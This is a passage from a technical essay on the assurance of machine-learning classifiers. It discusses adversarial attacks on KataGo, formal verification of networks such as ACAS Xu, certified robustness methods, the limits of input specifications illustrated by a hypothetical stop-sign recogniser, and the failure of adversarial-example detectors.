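The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have trouble with a long ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, and with enough search it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played the transformer before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version trained further won 78% at 65,536 visits. The relative computation for this attack is high partly because the transformer took little computation to train. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where distance should be less of an obstacle.

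Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the vulnerability, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits its blind spots. That would also explain why playing strength offers little protection. In their experiment, the transformer became vulnerable to ring attacks early in training and did not become less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

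The defences gave some protection. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, says that finding attacks took more computation than it did against the undefended program. Some attacks also failed once KataGo looked further ahead. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine rounds of such training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

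### New networks in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the ring adversary's average chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. This figure measures resistance to an existing attack, and the paper leaves the design of new ones to future research. New attacks might succeed more often, since KataGo had become nearly immune to the original adversary before it lost to a version of that adversary with more training.

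KataGo has since adopted transformers too, with official support starting in version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026. The project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones and plans to use them for self-play as well. The win rates in the table come from older networks and don't carry over to these. But Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect a change of architecture alone to remove the weakness.

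### An exact domain that nobody can enumerate

Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives $3^{361}$, or about $10^{172}$, arrangements. Roughly one in a hundred of these is legal. KataGo's 57 million training games contained on the order of $10^{10}$ positions, so training covered about one legal position in $10^{160}$. Its developers had to rely on the network to generalise to the rest.

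Smaller boards have fewer positions, but the number does not fall quickly. Wu considers Go on an 8 by 8 board tentatively solved, though not rigorously. For 9 by 9, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announces a collection of analysed openings about 70% larger than the previous one, and the evaluations of some lines still changed substantially. The ring and gift attacks succeeded only on boards of at least 11 by 11, which have too many positions to check them all. In Awari, a game small enough for a complete table of perfect play, *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that two programs once thought almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

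An exact input specification lets an engineer reject every invalid input, but it doesn't identify the valid inputs that a program mishandles. If the sign recogniser's makers managed to write their condition on 150,528 pixel values, they, like KataGo's developers, could not blame a vague specification for the remaining errors and would still have to find them.

The win rates above are almost no guide to how often KataGo blunders in ordinary games, because Wang and colleagues optimised their adversaries to produce these positions, using moves that lose to amateurs. They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. But the rarity of these positions depended on nobody knowing the pattern. After the attack became public, online players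 began to find ring positions of their own, and KataGo's developers added some of them to its training.

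## Guarantees that cover a whole region of inputs

Nobody can check every legal Go position, but a proof can cover many inputs without checking them one at a time. Hoare's argument about division covers every pair of numbers that meets the precondition because it traces what the program does to any such pair. Researchers can reason about a trained network in the same way, by treating its weights as known constants and its input as any point in a chosen region. A successful proof rules out errors everywhere in that region, including on inputs that no tester or attacker would have found. It also gives a reason to think that all members of a category behave alike, which Hamlet and Taylor found missing from testing by category.

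### Propagating bounds and splitting cases

Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier starts from ranges for the inputs and works out ranges for the outputs. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, $y$, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because $y$ could reach 2 only if both units were 1 for the same $x$, which never happens.

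The verifier then splits the region into two cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ equals $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ equals $-x$, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for the whole region.

Units like these, which replace negative values with zero, are called ReLUs. Once a case fixes which ReLUs are at zero, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the cases by computing tighter bounds. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, bounds each layer with linear functions instead of plain ranges, so its bounds reflect that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x$. A run ends with a proof, a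 counterexample or a timeout.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed to look up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns.

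Every input is a physical quantity with a numerical range, so engineers can define the input domain exactly. They can also state some of the required behaviour in numbers. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested covers encounters in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The network must not choose "clear of conflict" anywhere in this region. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in under eight hours. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out an error between the simulated points.

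Another property covered aircraft with a large vertical separation when the previous advice was "weak left". The network should repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict", but the verifier found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

A third property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. 35 networks violated it, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The engineers had specified a property they didn't need, which can happen even when a network has only five numerical inputs.

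Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when one property took four and a half days of computation and the verifier still ran out of time on four networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 186 queries, each pairing one of the ten properties with one network. Three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. They also found counterexamples to all 50 queries in another set, which concerned whether the networks' outputs are monotonic.

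Most of the ten properties cover only part of the input domain, and these proofs don't show that following the advice prevents collisions. That would require a separate analysis.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. An input very close to a decision boundary can therefore get a different answer on the aircraft's computer than it would in exact arithmetic. The verifier may also round. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in theirs because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct proofs.

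To allow for such errors, the competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly missed the stated conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet its conditions exactly, but a counterexample still earns full points if the network's output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001.

Verifiers can earn points for contradictory answers to the same query. On 50 queries about cruise control, α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other verifiers each returned 17 counterexamples. At least one query therefore received both a proof and a counterexample. None of the three verifiers lost points, so the organisers must have accepted both answers.

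*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that existing network verifiers can't show that the software running a network is free of faults. It provides test problems written in plain C, so that tools for checking ordinary programs can analyse the actual calculations, including rounding. The largest networks in these problems have about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern image classifier has.

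### Certified accuracy on images

For images, the region is usually every array within a perturbation budget of one photograph, and the property to prove is that the label stays the same throughout the region. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves this property. It cannot exceed robust accuracy measured under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, because no attack can succeed where a proof holds. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

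Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the network with the highest certified accuracy for each budget. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Images and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

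Slow verification accounts for little of the shortfall at 8/255, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the images. The network therefore classifies at least 20% of the test images correctly even though they have a real counterexample nearby. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget, but that accuracy is not proven. Other methods also certify more images than the table shows, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity, discussed below, as the clear leaders at 8/255.

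### Verification competitions in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers on 25 sets of queries. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the main track. The people who propose queries often filter out the easy ones and choose networks small enough to analyse, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification would work in practice.

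| Query set, 2026 | Queries | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent a proof, although some of its 18 queries allow a change to only one pixel. The traffic sign queries are the closest to the running example, and no verifier proved any of them. They cover three networks that distinguish 43 kinds of sign, with three photographs per network and five budgets per photograph. The best network is 96.45% accurate on unaltered German signs. These networks round most of their internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory and power, which probably makes them harder to analyse. Still, the 36 counterexamples are real errors.

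Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote most of it. Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no answer that the organisers marked as wrong. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was marked as wrong, though some of these were counterexamples reported incorrectly.

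The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a proof, so they count a claimed proof as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. This makes it hard to interpret a result on 200 queries about vision transformers, where a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN did so for 123. The people who proposed these queries had already removed the images for which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other queries. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

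### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained guarantees for ImageNet classifiers without analysing their weights. Their method builds a new classifier $g$ from any existing classifier $f$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \ P\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

That is, $g$ returns the answer that $f$ gives most often when random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel value. If this answer has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of

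$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The formula comes from the case where $f$ changes its answer at a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the picture's side, the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ from the picture, as in Ford and colleagues' calculation. If an attacker moves the picture towards the boundary by less than $2.33\sigma$, more than half of the noisy copies still fall on that side, so the majority answer stays the same. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for boundaries of any shape.

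With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius $R$ is about 1.16. Two random arrays the size of an ImageNet picture are about 158 apart, since each of the 150,528 values contributes on average 1/6 to the squared distance. The usual L∞ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations more than five times as long as $R$, so this certificate doesn't cover most of the attacks used to measure robust accuracy on ImageNet.

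Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so developers classify many noisy copies and calculate a lower bound for $p$ that holds with high confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.8\sigma$. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but makes the picture harder to recognise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range of a pixel value. Many developers therefore clean up each noisy copy before classifying it, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models as highly effective for this. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

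A stated radius is reliable only if the argument for it is sound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it estimates the effect of the noise with a linear approximation of the network. Unless someone also bounds the approximation error, the guarantee applies to the approximation and may not hold for the network itself.

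### Networks with limited sensitivity

Developers can also design a network so that its output can't change quickly. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance moves the list of scores by at most $L$ times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for L2 perturbations:

$$R = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

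If the network has a Lipschitz bound $L$ of 1 and its two highest scores are 3 and 2, no perturbation shorter than about 0.71 can change the answer. The network produces these scores anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation, and it doesn't depend on random sampling. It is hard to keep $L$ small while the network still learns to classify well. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives a valid $L$ for any ordinary network, but it is usually so large that the certificates are useless.

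Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion using layers that preserve distances. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier ones.

Because the calculation takes so little computation, a sign recogniser of this type could compute a certificate for every picture the camera takes. But Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the recogniser confidently labels a half-shaded stop sign as a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images.

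### How much of the domain the certificates cover

Suppose someone certified all 10,000 of CIFAR-10's test images with a budget of 8/255. Each certified region covers at most 16/255 of the range of each pixel value. Together, the regions fill at most this share of the space of all pixel arrays:

$$10{,}000 \times \left(\frac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3690}$$

The share of images in the input domain that fall inside a certified region is a more useful measure of coverage than the volume of the regions. Photographs occupy only a minute part of pixel space, and the rest is static that needs no guarantee, so even small regions could in principle contain many photographs. However, brightening a test picture by 9 levels takes it outside its region, and so does a slight camera movement that shifts an edge in the picture by one pixel. Certificates for old photographs of stop signs will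 therefore rarely apply to new ones.

### No formula for a stop sign

The sign recogniser's makers want to prove something about the whole input domain $X$:

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad f(x) = \text{“stop sign”}$$

For ACAS Xu, engineers can define the input domain $X$ with a few inequalities, but nobody can do the same for photographs of undamaged stop signs. Proofs about images avoid this problem by assuming that every pixel array near a labelled photograph has the same label. Even with faster computers, no human or AI prover can prove the property the makers want until someone states it formally.

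Researchers have tried to get round this by describing changes to an image with a few numbers. Let $G$ turn a list of numbers $\theta$ into a picture, and let $\Theta$ be the permitted range of those numbers. The property then becomes

$$\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta: \quad f(G(\theta)) = y$$

A simple lighting model $G$, for example, multiplies every pixel value by $a$ and adds $b$. The verifier can treat $G$ as an extra layer in front of the network, which leaves two inputs, $a$ and $b$, instead of 150,528 pixel values. This covers uniform changes in brightness and contrast, but not a tree's shadow across half the sign.

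The MetaRoom queries in the 2026 competition apply the idea to camera movement. They use detailed 3D scans of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel can change as the camera moves or turns. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to six. But each query covers only a tiny movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. With queries that cover so little distance, a straight approach to one sign in one scene from 50 metres away would take 2.5 million of them.

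Other queries use a trained image generator as $G$. One set applies a slant to handwritten digits, and several verifiers settled all 72 queries, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. In another set, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best verifiers proved 8 of these 21 queries and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample shows that the requested and estimated distances disagree, but the generator may have caused the disagreement by drawing the vehicle at the wrong distance.

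With a generator, the recogniser's makers could prove that their network correctly labels every stop sign image the generator can produce within the permitted ranges. To extend the guarantee to their declared domain, they would have to show that the generator can produce every photograph that meets the specification, which again requires a formal definition of those photographs.

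## Does meeting the input specification give assurance?

Without a proof that covers the whole domain, the sign recogniser's makers have a specification, test results and a customer who keeps to the contract. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as good enough grounds for confidence that a system will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risk, "while operating within its defined scope". That last phrase limits what has to be shown but doesn't help show it, so an input being in scope isn't by itself a reason to expect a correct output.

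### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on an input specification has four premises:

- Naming premise: an input specification consists of conditions that people can state, such as "daylight" or "within 50 metres".
- Error premise: the model misclassifies some inputs that meet all these conditions.
- Separation premise: the stated conditions do not separate the inputs that the model gets wrong from those it gets right.
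- Sampling premise: a test bounds the error rate only for the distribution from which the test inputs came.

The error premise alone shows that meeting the specification does not guarantee a correct output. In Hoare's notation, a single input that satisfies $P$ and gets the wrong output makes $P\{Q\}R$ false. Such inputs include scenes with patches on a wall, cluttered photographs and Go positions with rings of stones. The errors in Go cannot be blamed on a vaguely worded specification.

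A defender of specifications could accept these counterexamples and tighten the wording. If every failure involved a sign more than 40 metres away, the makers could change "50 metres" to "40 metres" and keep their promise. The separation premise rules out this kind of repair. Let $c(x)$ be the list of named conditions for an input $x$: its distance, light level, rainfall and so on. The premise holds if there are two inputs with the same correct label $y$ such that

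$$c(x) = c(x'), \qquad f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y$$

Any specification written in terms of $c$ must then allow both inputs or neither. Invisible noise is the clearest case, because it changes no property that a person would think to name.

The naming premise makes the separation premise likely for photographs but doesn't prove it. In the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the five numbers that engineers name are the network's entire input. This means $c(x)$ is $x$, so the separation premise is false, and engineers can define the domain to exclude exactly the inputs in a failing region.

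The sampling premise is needed because most engineers would settle for a low error rate. Let $\text{Op}$ be the distribution that the test sampled and $\text{Op}'$ the distribution in use. If no input is more than $k$ times as frequent in use as in the test, then

$$\lambda' = \sum_{x \in X} \text{Op}'(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is misclassified}] \ \le\ k \sum_{x \in X} \text{Op}(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is misclassified}] = k\lambda$$

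A good test result is still reassuring if $k$ is 2, but not if $k$ is 5,000. The specification puts no limit on $k$, because it lists the permitted inputs without their frequencies. An attacker can submit only inputs that the test would almost never have drawn. The assurance from testing therefore fails if someone chooses inputs to cause errors, or if the frequencies change enough.

How inputs are chosen can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 to a clean accuracy of 94.85%. When they added random noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel value, or about 8 levels out of 255, the network kept 97.64% of its correct answers on average, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

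### Familiar to people and new to the network

Suppose one factory makes stop signs from a reflective sheeting with a fine honeycomb texture. Their shape, colour, size and lettering are standard, and a road inspector would approve them. Such a sign, seen from 20 metres away on a dry afternoon, meets every condition in the recogniser's specification.

The network computes its own features, $h(x)$, rather than those conditions. Training selected these features because they helped classify the training images. If nearly all the signs in those images had smooth sheeting, the network may have learned to treat a smooth red surface as strong evidence of a stop sign. A honeycomb sign then has an ordinary $c(x)$ but an $h(x)$ unlike that of any stop sign in the training set. Training has done little to control the network's answer for such features, which may be closer to those of a wire fence.

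People overlook such differences because the named conditions reflect what affects human drivers, and the sheeting's texture doesn't affect them. Engineers can't simply rewrite the specification in terms of $h$ either, because rules about a network's internal values are opaque, as Dario and colleagues noted.

### One sign in 100,000

Suppose honeycomb signs make up 1 in 100,000 of the images from which the makers draw their test. The recogniser gets every one of them wrong and everything else right. The probability that a test of 30,000 images contains no honeycomb sign is

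$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$$

In that case the makers see no errors. To find a 95% upper bound on the error rate, they look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-\lambda)^{30{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{30{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

This bound is correct. The true error rate is ten times lower.

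Now a customer uses the recogniser in a town where 5% of the stop signs came from the honeycomb factory. These signs alone produce an error rate of 5%, which is 500 times the bound. If each sign counts as one image, a driver who passes 20 stop signs a day will pass, on average, one a day that the recogniser misses. On the roads represented in the test, the same driver would pass one about every 14 years.

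The customer has kept to the contract, because the signs in the town are undamaged and the recogniser is used on them in daylight, in dry weather and from less than 50 metres away. Nobody has made a statistical mistake either, but the test result applies to a different mixture of signs from the one in the town.

Including a honeycomb sign in the test would hardly have helped the makers. They would most likely have seen a single error, which supports a bound of about 1 in 6,300. To learn more from that error, they would have to look at a picture of an ordinary stop sign and guess that the sheeting caused it. A test would need about 300,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one honeycomb sign. Testing by category would need far fewer images, but only if sheeting were already a category.

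An attacker who knew about the weakness could replace the sign at one junction with a genuine, undamaged honeycomb sign. The error rate at that junction would then be 100%.

### The specification as the population for a failure rate

A reliability engineer might object that nobody should have read the specification as a guarantee in the first place. On this view, its purpose is to define a population of inputs, and tests then estimate how often the component fails on that population. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a way to estimate the failure rate $\lambda$ of a classifier. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, made it part of a larger safety argument. They start from the risk that is tolerable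 for a whole vehicle, trace how component failures could lead to an accident, and work out what error rate the classifier may have. They then estimate its actual rate in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all the images in a cell have the same correct label.
2. Use data that represent operation to estimate $\text{Op}_i$, the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$.
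3. Sample points from the cell to estimate $\lambda_i$, the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Add up the cells, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate into an upper confidence bound on the total:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

This uses more evidence than an ordinary test because it checks the inputs close to each image as well as the image itself. It also counts robustness only where the robust answer is correct.

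Photographs have too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate frequencies from the compressed versions, and test a random selection of cells around images they have collected. One of their case studies is a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the robot's mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. According to the reliability estimates, such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

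The objection explains assurance better than reliance on the specification does, but accepting it also means accepting the argument's conclusion, because the confidence comes from estimates of $\text{Op}_i$ and $\lambda_i$ that the specification does not supply. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their data must represent the operating distribution and that it may not in practice, since developers usually collect training data in balanced classes.

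If a cell contains no collected image, the full method takes the majority vote of the model's own answers as the correct label. If a model were always wrong about honeycomb signs, the vote would give their cells the wrong label, and the method would count those cells as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the vote is a strong assumption wherever a model performs very badly. The version for photographs avoids the vote only by leaving out cells around uncollected pictures.

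They also suggest updating the estimated distribution during operation and watching for sudden changes. This might alert the makers to the town's unusual signs if the compressed images preserve the texture. In a study of an underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each picture to eight numbers, which kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. Compression like this could easily remove a faint honeycomb texture too.

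### Rarity without an attacker

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for models in benign environments. Worst-case robustness matters for security because an attacker looks for the worst input, but safety depends on how probable an error is under the variation that actually occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers who search for any adversarial example are likely to devote their effort to inputs that will hardly ever occur. They propose searching for those that are relatively likely to occur in use.

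This is right for invisible noise. PRBench also shows what a developer could lose by preparing for attacks that never happen. The table gives the approximate share of all test images that each network gets right, calculated by combining clean accuracy with the share of correct answers that survive random noise.

| CIFAR-10 network | No noise | Random noise up to 0.03 | Random noise up to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
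| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% |

Noise barely reduces the adversarially trained network's accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe this as an added benefit of training against attacks. But with the weaker noise, that network still makes more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one, because its accuracy on clean inputs is lower.

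The honeycomb signs, fused kidneys and striped fences involve no attacker, however. An input is rare only relative to some distribution, and the objection holds only if the distribution in use resembles the one in which the input was rare. Zhao accepts this condition, which is the sampling premise, and advises engineers that the distributions behind a robustness estimate should reflect the system's operational profile.

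Rare errors can also be unevenly spread. A honeycomb sign stands on the same corner every day, so the same drivers pass it repeatedly. An error rate that seems negligible for one car may not be for a fleet. If a million cars each pass 20 stop signs a day, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 means 200 missed signs a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rest of the car.

### Narrowing the specification

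Another response is to keep the specification but exclude the inputs that cause failures. This can work well when failures occur under conditions that engineers can name and measure. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply this approach to a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a person, trace its possible causes, and turn those causes into numerical conditions. Fog, for example, has five grades, the worst being visibility below 60 metres. They then run simulations and train a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions, to find limits that separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

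The published limits still need work. In certain light and visibility, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, but another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if less than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour. The rules therefore contradict each other at 60 km/h in drizzle. Engineers can at least see and fix this because the rules consist of named quantities.

A decision tree can split the domain only along the quantities it receives. If a honeycomb sign and a smooth one have the same distance, light and rainfall, no limit on those quantities will separate them. The makers would have to discover the problem before they knew to add sheeting to the list. They could then exclude honeycomb signs, but the car would still have to stop at them, and the makers' assurance would not cover 5% of the town's signs.

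An input specification is useful only if someone can check whether an image meets it without already knowing the correct answer. If the specification were narrowed all the way to "images that the recogniser classifies correctly", the promise would always hold, but a customer would need to know what the sign says to tell whether the promise covered a given image.

### Monitors that reject inputs

An input monitor is a program that scores each input and rejects suspicious ones. Its criteria don't have to be ones that people can state, so it could in principle use the network's own features, $h(x)$. Engineers might want it to reject inputs outside the specification and to catch valid inputs that the model will get wrong.

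ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, tests whether a monitor can enforce an input specification. Hendrycks and colleagues took a larger version of ImageNet and removed all pictures of the usual 1,000 classes. From the rest, they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. For example, a picture of a Tyrannosaurus rex is out of scope but resembles triceratops, which is one of the 1,000 classes. They used the classifier's confidence as the monitor and treated low confidence as a sign that a picture was out of scope.

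The researchers scored each monitor by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every intruder ranks as more suspicious than every valid picture. Random ranking gives 16.67%, the share of intruders in the test. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, which follows from the way the researchers chose the pictures. But DenseNet-121, which had no part in the selection, scored 16.1%, and the transformer DeiT-base scored only 24.8%. More elaborate scores made no substantial difference. These networks are several years old, and the pictures were selected to be hard, so the results don't show how monitors perform on typical intruders.

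Even a perfect monitor of this kind would accept a honeycomb sign, because the sign is in scope. Catching it requires a monitor for the second purpose, and most of the evidence on those comes from adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. One detector was a second network that learned to tell altered images from clean ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then treated "altered" as an extra class, number $N+1$, with the score

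$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here $Z_F(x)_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. If the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary attack on the combined function therefore finds images that fool the classifier and that the detector does not flag. The attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% longer than before on digits and less than 5% longer on CIFAR-10.

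Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. This extends the separation premise beyond conditions that people can state, because several of the detectors used statistics of the pixels or of the network's internal values, and these did not separate the failures either once the attacker took them into account.

There is a theoretical reason to expect detection to be difficult. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector for attacks at distance $\varepsilon$ would yield a robust classifier for attacks at distance $\varepsilon/2$. If an attacker has moved an image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the classifier can search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of the result for an image that the detector accepts. It will find one, since the original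 is in range. That image is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so if the detector is robust, the model labels it correctly. The search is far too slow to use, but it shows that a claim of robust detection implies that a robust classifier exists. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time.

Newer detectors do better but don't solve the problem. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a system in which a second network learns from attacks aimed at both itself and the classifier. The system rejects an image if the second network gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. The table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector when the attacker knew about the detector.

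| Images | False alarms on clean images | L∞ attack, budget 8/255 | L2 attack, budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.1% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 5.3% | 51% | 38% |

The second network was trained only on L∞ attacks, and an L2 budget of 3.0 is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the 96% partly reflects a stronger attack. Older detectors did substantially worse against the L∞ attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, describes another detector, which compares an image with many general text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns of similarity. It performed well even on kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but those attacks targeted only the model's class scores, which makes them easier to detect.

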